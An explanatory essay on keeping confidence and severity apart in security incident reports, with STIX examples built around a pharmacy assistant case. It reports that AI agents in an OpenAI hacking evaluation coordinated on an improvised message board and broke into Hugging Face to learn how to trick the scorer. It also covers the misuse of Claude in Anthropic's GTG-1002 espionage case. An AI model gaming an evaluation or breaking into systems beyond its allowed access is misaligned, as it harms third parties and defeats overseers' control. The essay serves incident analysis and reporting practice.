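Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, about 1%, flag real attacks. There are so many harmless inputs that even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are real attacks.

The seller might truthfully advertise that 99% of alerts are right if half of the inputs in its tests were attacks. The same detector's figure could fall to 1% at the pharmacy, where attacks are much rarer. Readers therefore need to know how common attacks were in the tests.

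Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 100, that share would be about 1%. Reducing false alarms raises it much more, and so does requiring a second detector to agree. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 47% of the inputs that both flagged would be attacks. In practice, the same odd sentence may well fool both detectors, which would make the share lower.

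An alert that nobody has examined should start with a confidence of about 1%, not 95%. Low confidence doesn't reduce the possible harm, so analysts should examine an alert about the whole customer database before one about a single order, even if both are probably false.

### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating its extent. On 13 November it published a full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter summary with the same title. Anthropic called the group behind the campaign GTG-1002.

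| Claim | How firmly Anthropic made it | Evidence it published |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | "High confidence" in the summary, stated as fact in the full report | None for the attribution |
| The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few | Stated as fact | Types of organisation, but no names |
| AI did 80–90% of the tactical work | An estimate that its analysis "confirms" | A description of the speed and volume of requests |
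| It was the first large cyberattack carried out mostly without people | "We believe" | An account of the campaign, with no comparison to other cases |
| Other developers' models probably behave similarly | "Likely" or "probably" | None, since Anthropic can see only how people use Claude |

The attribution is the hardest claim for a reader to assess. Anthropic presents it as a judgment in the summary but states it without that qualification in the full report, and doesn't explain the basis for it in either. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the attribution, such as account details it didn't want to reveal, but an outsider can't tell whether its high confidence was well-founded or just a strong hunch.

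The 80–90% figure seems more precise than it is, because Anthropic doesn't define what it counted. In one of its examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person reviews the results for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share would be about 3–5%, well below the 10–20% of effort that Anthropic estimates. It might be much larger if measured by important decisions, since people chose the targets and approved each move from scouting to attack.

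Anthropic also said that the speed of the campaign "proves" the model was working autonomously. A rate of several requests a second does show that a program was sending them, not someone typing, but it doesn't show how many choices the attackers had already written into that program.

A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the summary's claim that the AI made "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The original rate was too high, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. But Anthropic dated the correction and quoted both versions, so a reader can see which claim changed. The new rate is still too fast for a person, and the correction has no bearing on who the attackers were.

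Some security researchers criticised the report for giving defenders no indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses. It also contains no logs or attacker prompts. The criticism is fair with regard to public evidence, but Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some of them may be able to check parts of its account. The victims could confirm that someone broke in, but evidence of how much of the work Claude did would still come largely from Anthropic's own records.

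On this evidence, it is reasonable to accept that attackers misused Claude on a serious scale, since Anthropic could see the misuse directly and had some reason to be embarrassed by it. The attribution to China and the exact degree of autonomy deserve less confidence. If Anthropic had put the whole report in one STIX object, a single confidence score would have covered all of these claims.

### The first accounts of the Hugging Face breach

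In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face announced that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company said firmly that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, based on a log of more than 17,000 events that it had analysed with AI.

Hugging Face said that it hadn't finished checking whether the attack had affected customers' data and that it didn't know which model was involved. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, but they did little harm because the company had said the model was unknown. A list of possible causes should usually allow for one that nobody has thought of.

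OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but OpenAI didn't yet connect this with the breach. According to its August technical report, it made the connection on 20 July, after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026) highlights this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

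The best evidence in the case is that two companies' records matched on several specific points, even though OpenAI had good reason to hope they wouldn't. The companies had gathered the records separately and for different reasons.

In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote "we now know" that its own models had driven the incident. OpenAI published no logs, but Hugging Face later repeated the attribution in its technical timeline. High confidence in this claim was justified within a week of the first disclosure.

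OpenAI was nearly as firm about the motive. It said that "all evidence suggests" that the models were intent on solving ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and that they broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. Fortune (2026) reported the same motive on 29 July. The evidence for the motive was weaker than the evidence for the attribution, because Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents did there, but only OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning.

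The announcement also didn't say when OpenAI had discovered the activity, only that its security team had done so "internally". Readers could easily have assumed that the discovery came before Hugging Face's disclosure, but it came three days after. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, Reuters reported the delay, and OpenAI replied that the article contained "several inaccuracies" without saying what they were. A denial that unspecific shouldn't change anyone's confidence much. OpenAI's August report confirmed that there had been a delay.

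OpenAI's description of the main model changed too. On 21 July OpenAI called it "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later OpenAI called it a research prototype it had never intended to release. In August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) described it as "comparable in scale" to Sol. These descriptions can all be true, since a model can be more capable than another of the same size, but "pre-release" had suggested that the public would soon be using it.

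OpenAI added dated July updates to its original announcement. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes aren't a failure of public reporting, but that changing the claims silently would have been. That seems right. Dated updates also let readers check later how often a company had to revise its early claims.

### What the August reports changed

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published theirs the same day. The reports mainly revised the earlier account of the agents' motive. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any ExploitGym task, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check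 how they had got the answers. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

The order of events strongly supports this account, because agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them. The agents' written reasoning also supports it, though METR had to rely on AI to search most of that reasoning. METR is suitably careful in saying that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary of the same name that some agents did want solutions to particular tasks.

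OpenAI's technical report is closer to the original story. It describes agents that expected Hugging Face to have relevant solutions and broke into it "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". That phrase is broad enough to include tricking the scorer, so the reports don't directly contradict each other. A reader who saw only OpenAI's report would probably still think the agents went there to steal answers.

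METR also estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran the research prototype and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI's July announcement had named Sol first and did not give each model's share, so some readers may have overestimated Sol's role.

Some of METR's other numbers come from small samples. For example, it checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. The 95% Wilson interval for that share is 17% to 48%, so a report can safely say that this agent was influential, but not that it directed 30% of the others.

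The choice of transcripts mattered as well. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample is useful for studying the attack, but not for estimating how many agents joined it. After METR pointed out the limitations, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of which were already in the first set. METR estimates that it eventually had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With the larger set, the investigators also discovered that they had misunderstood some of what they had read. For instance, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project, but it was an agent's name.

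METR's investigation was only partly independent. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions with them. It could also remove non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted. It also admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

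These disclosures make the report more trustworthy, because readers can see where to be careful. They also show that its conclusions don't verify everything OpenAI wrote. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and they didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In this investigation, METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and the agreed questions didn't cover training.

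The two August reports are not independent sources on the agents' motives, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts for METR's account and used METR's findings in its own. Hugging Face's own logs do provide a second, independent source for the break-in itself.

The technical report also revealed earlier warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access to an internal server. It took the server offline and blocked the routes they had used, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

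The warnings look obvious in hindsight, but to judge the staff fairly, a reader would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. False alarms can't fully explain the staff's mistake, though. They had investigated the June alert and correctly concluded that the activity was real, but they badly underestimated how much harm the agents could do.

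## Keeping confidence and severity apart in one report

If OpenAI's staff had combined their two judgments about the June alert into one score, later reviewers could not have told that the staff were right about the activity and wrong about the harm.

That is one reason to record confidence and severity separately. The full argument has four premises.

### The argument for two fields

The first premise is that confidence and severity call for different actions. Suppose the pharmacy has two reports. One describes a leak with a harm of 90 out of 100 and is 10% likely to be true. The other describes a leak with a harm of 10 and is 90% likely to be true. Multiplying the likelihood by the harm gives 9 for both, but the pharmacy should investigate the first report and go straight to repairing the flaw the second describes.

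The two reports deserve different responses even if only average losses matter, as a simple calculation shows. Assume that a repair counts as a loss of 5 on the same scale and prevents all the harm. A check counts as a loss of 1, always gives the right answer, and is quick enough that nothing gets worse in the meantime.

| Average cost | 10% chance of harm 90 | 90% chance of harm 10 |
|---|---|---|
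| Do nothing | 9 | 9 |
| Repair at once | 5 | 5 |
| Check, then repair if the report is true | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 |

Checking is the cheapest choice for the first report because the pharmacy will probably find that it doesn't need the repair. For the second report, checking is a waste because the pharmacy will almost certainly need the repair anyway. The product of 9 correctly gives the cost of doing nothing, but it doesn't show what to do instead.

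Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, prefer to define risk as "probability and consequence". They call the common definition, probability times consequence, misleading because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance.

The second premise is that confidence and severity change on different evidence. At the pharmacy, finding the reply in the server log would raise confidence, while looking up the product codes could raise severity. Either change would raise a combined score, so a reader who saw the increase would have to ask which one had occurred.

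The third premise is that confidence and severity are partly for different people to judge. The pharmacy knows its own evidence, but each company that receives its warning knows its own exposure. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a hazard, a source of danger, from the risk that remains once someone has safeguards. The ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but crossing it in a rowboat is far riskier than in an ocean liner. Similarly, a planted document is a small risk to a company whose assistant can only read help pages. If the pharmacy has already multiplied its own harm into the score, that company can't substitute the harm it would face itself.

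The division isn't complete, because only the pharmacy can say how badly its customers were hurt, and a recipient may have evidence the pharmacy lacks, such as a copy of the same document in its own store.

The fourth premise is that a reader can't recover confidence and severity from a single combined score. A score of 9 could come from 10% confidence and a severity of 90, from 30% and 30, or from 90% and 10. A report should therefore state the two judgments separately and leave any combining to the person who has to act, who can still multiply them.

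### Combined scores in practice

Splunk, which makes software that searches a company's logs for signs of attack, combines confidence and severity in one risk score. Splunk's *How are risk score calculated for RBA* (2025) multiplies impact by confidence and divides by 100. In its example, a rule that detects a certain kind of download has an impact of 80 and a confidence of 70, so a match gets a risk score of 56.

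Splunk defines confidence as how accurately a rule finds real threats without raising false alarms. Confidence therefore describes the rule, so two alerts from the same rule start with the same confidence even if one was obviously triggered by an employee doing routine work. Splunk admits that both inputs are "somewhat arbitrary" because they depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the rule.

Under Splunk's own guidance, rules with low confidence need more validation before anyone acts, while a threat with critical impact needs an urgent response that may involve top management. Yet a hypothetical rule with an impact of 90 and a confidence of 20 gets a risk score of 18, and so does one with an impact of 20 and a confidence of 90. Splunk's dashboard would give both a yellow badge, the colour for the lowest scores. An analyst who prioritised by badge colour could easily leave a possible catastrophe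 until last.

Splunk then adds up the scores for each device or user, with no upper limit. This is useful because several weak signs on one computer may together deserve attention. But the total can count the same thing repeatedly. In another of Splunk's examples, a test server reaches 480 after six alerts from a single search, although the activity may not matter on a test server. The dashboard shows that only one search was responsible, and Splunk publishes the impact and confidence of its standard rules, so a careful analyst can still separate the score into its parts.

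Severity can also end up in the confidence field. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (Kekatos, Curcă et al., 2026) describes a system that collects reports from several security tools. The software that imported vulnerabilities had set confidence to ten times the CVSS severity score, capped at 100.

Under that rule, EchoLeak would have a confidence of 93 with Microsoft's score and 75 with the NVD's, although both accepted that the flaw existed. A worse problem is that the NVD gives a flaw 10.0 as a precaution when its details are unpublished, so the rule would assign the highest possible confidence to a flaw about which little is known.

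Kekatos and colleagues call such scores ad hoc and include them in a measure of how directly a source witnessed something. This is tidier, but a CVSS score isn't evidence of what anyone witnessed either.

### Triage needs one ranking

According to Kekatos and colleagues, a typical security team receives several thousand alerts a day and ignores most of them. Analysts don't have time for every alert, so they need a ranking to decide which to open first, which separate scores for confidence and severity don't provide.

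The team can work out the order for handling reports from the confidence and severity fields when a report arrives, and it may want more than one order. A pharmacy could have one queue for the people who investigate and another for the people who make repairs. A report with a 10% chance of harm rated 90 would go near the top of the first queue, and a report with a 90% chance of harm rated 10 would go in the second. A single ranking by confidence times severity would give both reports the same rank.

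A team can also set priorities without multiplying anything. Kekatos and colleagues run suspicious software in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can't do any damage, and give each finding one of three grades.

| Grade | Evidence | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | At least one source besides the sandbox supports it | Software may act on it automatically |
| Attested | Only the sandbox supports it, but it is a behaviour or something the sandbox saw directly | An analyst reviews it |
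| Observed | Only the sandbox supports it, and it is a passive trace, such as an address | It stays on file as context |

The next step depends only on confidence. That makes sense for automatic blocking, where the main worry is blocking something harmless. It works less well for deciding what a person should look at first. Because the grade doesn't include severity, a single trace of an attack that could shut down a hospital would stay on file with traces of minor nuisances. The team would need a separate severity field to find it.

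### Severity is uncertain too

Severity can still be uncertain after it is separated from confidence. Even if the pharmacy's manager assumes the screenshot is genuine, nobody knows yet whether the assistant can leak four people's orders or everyone's. A severity score of 80 could seem as overconfident as a claim that the leak certainly happened.

Kaplan and Garrick's answer is to list the possibilities. For them, a risk analysis asks what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, and the risk is the whole list of answers. The manager's list on the first day might look like this:

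| What may be true | Probability | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaked nothing | 80% | 0 |
| It can leak only these four orders | 12% | 30 |
| It can leak any customer's orders | 8% | 80 |

Kaplan and Garrick would add a row for possibilities that nobody has thought of, with a probability of its own.

It is also easy to make a combined score too high by multiplying the chance of any leak by the harm from the worst one. For this list, that gives 20% × 80, or 16. The average harm across the list is only 10, the sum of 12% × 30 (3.6) and 8% × 80 (6.4).

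Kaplan and Garrick think a single number is not enough to communicate risk. They would draw a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level, and a family of curves to show uncertainty about those probabilities. Paté-Cornell (2025) also describes risk as a probability distribution of outcomes. Few support managers will draw a family of curves, but most could give the lowest and highest plausible harm and say what the difference depends on.

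The STIX incident extension allows only one whole number for criticality, but OASIS already accepts ranges for money. An Impact object for a financial loss has separate fields for the minimum and maximum amounts, and criticality could have them too.

### Assuming the worst

Assuming the worst is often prudent when people know little. A defender should act on weak evidence if a false alarm would waste an hour's work but a missed attack would mean losing the customer database.

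Even very weak evidence can justify acting. Suppose that turning off the lookup tool does 5 units of harm, leaving it on could do 80, and nobody can check anything before morning. Turning it off is worthwhile if the chance of the larger harm is above 5 ÷ 80, or about 6%. The chance on the manager's list is 8%, so the tool should be turned off tonight.

The manager can make that decision without pretending that the leak is certain. Caution is a good rule for acting on a report, but it causes trouble when applied to writing one. If every author records the worst case as fact, most reports become Critical, and readers can no longer tell which ones should be. People also have less reason to check a claim that already looks settled. Checking matters because knowing about a danger itself reduces the risk. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, a driver who knows there is a hole in the road around the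 corner faces less risk than one who doesn't.

Authors can put a worst-case figure in the severity field if they label it as one. They should not raise the confidence score as a precaution, because recipients may use that score to decide whether to block something or accuse someone.

### Fields that nobody fills in

Extra fields take more work, and people may leave them empty or fill them in out of habit. Good evidence supports this objection. FIRST retired the Report Confidence metric after noting that scorers usually chose the same value. In the Army field exercise that Samet described, many reports lacked a rating, and most of the rest were rated B2.

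Making every field compulsory would be a mistake, since it could produce more B2 ratings. Leaving a field blank is better, as long as the blank doesn't count as zero or as full confidence. STIX treats a missing confidence score as neither, so an author in a hurry can leave it out without misleading anyone.

Software can fill in some fields. The system that Kekatos and colleagues describe grades every finding automatically, using evidence it already holds. But software can count sources more easily than it can judge whether they are independent. Kekatos and colleagues point out that when test malware comes from a public collection that also serves as a second source, a match is almost guaranteed.

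If an author adds only one thing to a severity score, a sentence about the evidence would probably help readers more than a confidence number. An expert interviewed for *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) thought STIX gave rather little detail about where information comes from and how people assess it. A report's author usually knows these details already and can write "one customer's screenshot, which nobody has checked" in a few seconds.

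### When one number is legitimate

Combining the judgments is not always wrong. *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, by Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, reconciles Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk with classical expected utility theory. In that theory, a decision-maker multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The total is a single number that depends on that particular decision-maker's probabilities and values.

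An insurer that covers thousands of similar pharmacies, for example, can multiply the chance of a leak by the average cost of one, because losses roughly average out over so many customers. The result helps the insurer set a price, but a single pharmacy couldn't use it to decide whether to read its logs.

A combined number is on firm ground when it meets these conditions:

- The person who has to act calculates it, using their own exposure.
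- The confidence is a probability, and the harm is in units that people can sensibly add, such as money or the number of people affected.
- The harm is the average if the claim is true, not the worst case.
- The two inputs stay next to the result.

Splunk's score doesn't meet the second condition, because its impact values come from a scale with no units. Criticality has the same weakness, since the OASIS draft doesn't define a harm of 80 as twice as bad as a harm of 40. A rougher score may still be good enough to sort a queue, if nobody treats it as a measurement. The author can put it in the STIX extension's list of scores.

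### The pharmacy's record on the first day

In the next version of the pharmacy's case, the log of replies no longer exists, so no single check can settle the matter. The manager now starts with a confidence of 20, because the assistant's supplier says that about one in five complaints like this is genuine.

The manager records the incident on 14 September:

```json
{
  "type": "incident",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
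  "id": "incident--3f1c2a9e-7b54-4d0e-9a61-5c8e2f7b1d40",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--8a2d6c1f-05be-4f37-b9c4-2e7a90d3f615",
  "created": "2026-09-14T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-09-14T09:00:00.000Z",
  "name": "Assistant may have shown a customer other people's orders",
  "description": "CLAIM: The assistant showed one customer the real orders of four other people. CONFIDENCE: The probability, in percent, that this claim is true. Basis: one screenshot, and the supplier's estimate that one in five such complaints is genuine. Nobody has checked the order database. CRITICALITY: The worst plausible harm if the claim is true. Basis: nobody has tested which orders the assistant can reach. Total number of people affected: unknown.",
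  "confidence": 20,
  "extensions": {
    "extension-definition--ef765651-680c-498d-9894-99799f2fa126": {
      "extension_type": "property-extension",
      "determination": "suspected",
      "investigation_status": "new",
      "criticality": 80,
      "detection_methods": ["user-reporting"],
      "scores": [
        {
          "name": "Lowest plausible criticality",
          "value": 30,
          "description": "Applies if only these four orders can leak."
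        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

OASIS doesn't call the confidence score a probability, so an author who uses it as one has to say so in the description. Otherwise, a recipient could reasonably take the 20 as a low mark for the quality of the evidence.

Kaplan and Garrick make such a probability concrete by comparing it to drawing a numbered coupon. A confidence of 20 means that the manager is as sure of the claim as of drawing a number no higher than 200 from coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.

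The criticality of 80 is the top of a range, and the bottom is in the list of scores. This is a workaround, and a program that reads only the criticality field will miss the lower figure. The "user-reporting" value at least records, in machine-readable form, that the incident was discovered through a user's report.

The record leaves out the number of people affected, which readers will take to mean that the pharmacy isn't sharing it. The extension has no way to record that the number is unknown, so this has to go in the description.

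The claim that a planted document caused the leak gets its own object:

```json
{
  "type": "relationship",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "relationship--c47e1b90-6d2a-4a58-8f03-91b5d7e2ac64",
  "created": "2026-09-14T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-09-14T09:00:00.000Z",
  "relationship_type": "caused-by",
  "description": "CLAIM: The leak happened, and a planted document caused it. Confidence is the probability, in percent, that both parts are true. Basis: the manager's guess.",
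  "source_ref": "incident--3f1c2a9e-7b54-4d0e-9a61-5c8e2f7b1d40",
  "target_ref": "attack-pattern--5e90b3d7-2c1f-4b86-a7de-40f8c6913b2a",
  "confidence": 10
}
```

The manager thinks that if there was a leak, the chance that a planted document caused it is about half. With the chance of a leak at 20%, the chance that there was a leak and a planted document caused it is about 10%. The causal claim can't be more probable than the leak itself, because a planted document can't have caused a leak that never happened.

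### The second and third days

On 15 September an engineer compares the screenshot with the order database. All four people exist, and their orders match.

The manager can update the confidence score with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the assistant showed those orders, they would almost certainly match. The manager guesses that if it didn't, there was still a one-in-eight chance of a match, because a forger might have copied four real orders from elsewhere. The ratio is therefore 8.

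The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67%. The fragment below shows only the fields that change in the new version, although the published object would have to repeat the others:

```json
{
  "modified": "2026-09-15T14:30:00.000Z",
  "description": "[Confidence basis now reads:] The four orders in the screenshot match the order database. A forger could have copied them from elsewhere.",
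  "confidence": 67,
  "extensions": {
    "extension-definition--ef765651-680c-498d-9894-99799f2fa126": {
      "investigation_status": "open"
    }
  }
}
```

The criticality is still 80, because the match doesn't show which other orders the assistant could reach. The relationship's confidence rises to 33, half of the new figure.

On 18 September the engineer finds the document that the reply cited. It contains no hidden instructions. A staff member had written it as a training example and pasted in four real orders, and someone later added it to the store by accident. The engineer also tests the lookup tool and finds that it fetches only the customer's own orders.

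The manager judges these findings ten times as likely if the assistant leaked the orders as if it didn't. The ratio isn't higher, even though the document explains the screenshot so well, because the manager has already ruled out most forgers and the most likely one left is somebody who had seen the real orders, perhaps in this document. If that person forged the screenshot, the document's existence is less surprising. Each new ratio has to take the earlier evidence into account in this way, or the author will count some of it twice.

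The odds go from 2 to 1 to 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%. Meanwhile, the possible harm has shrunk to four orders of shampoo and vitamins:

```json
{
  "modified": "2026-09-18T11:00:00.000Z",
  "description": "[Bases now read:] CONFIDENCE: The document cited in the reply contains the same four orders. CRITICALITY: The lookup tool refused to fetch other customers' orders in tests.",
  "confidence": 95,
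  "extensions": {
    "extension-definition--ef765651-680c-498d-9894-99799f2fa126": {
      "determination": "confirmed",
      "criticality": 30,
      "impacted_entity_counts": {"customer-individual": 4},
      "incident_types": ["unauthorized-release", "unintentional"],
      "scores": [
        {
          "name": "Lowest plausible criticality",
          "value": 20,
          "description": "Applies if the customer has not shared the screenshot."
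        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The manager also revokes the relationship, because nobody planted the document as an attack.

The ratios of 8 and 10 are judgments, and another manager might choose different ones, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them very much. If both were half as large, the final probability would still be 83%.

### What the product would have shown

The table follows the two judgments and their product, which uses the unrounded probabilities.

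| Date | New evidence | Confidence | Criticality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | A customer's screenshot | 20 | 80 | 16 |
| 15 September | The orders match the database | 67 | 80 | 53 |
| 18 September | The document explains the leak, and the lookup tool is safe | 95 | 30 | 29 |

The last step is the most misleading. The pharmacy had become almost certain of the leak and had learned that it was small, but someone who saw only the product fall from 53 to 29 might well think the report was starting to look false.

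The product would also have been 29 if the criticality had stayed at 80 and the confidence had fallen to 36. In that case, the pharmacy would still need to investigate a possible leak of its whole customer database. As things are, it needs to delete a document, write to four customers and find out how a training example got into the store.

### Rules for writing a report

- Give each claim its own confidence score. State the claim in a sentence that could turn out to be true or false, and put a doubtful cause in a separate object from the event it may have caused.
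- Say what each number measures. If the confidence score is a probability, declare it. If the severity score is a worst case, declare that too, and say whose harm it describes.
- Give severity a range, and say what the range depends on. "30 if only these orders can leak, 80 if any order can" tells an engineer what to test next.
- State the basis of each judgment separately. Mention what nobody has checked, as well as what someone has found, and count sources that repeat each other as one.
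- Never write "unknown" as zero. Leave the number out and put the word "unknown" in the text. In a product, a zero for either judgment wipes out the other, so an unexamined report of a disaster would score the same as no report at all.
- Keep measured rates out of the confidence field. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a person's degree of belief. If an attack worked in three of ten tests, its frequency was 30%, but the author may be 99% sure that the flaw exists.
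- When a score changes, say which judgment changed and why, and keep the old version.
- If the report includes a combined score, name the person or system that calculated it, give the formula and keep both inputs.
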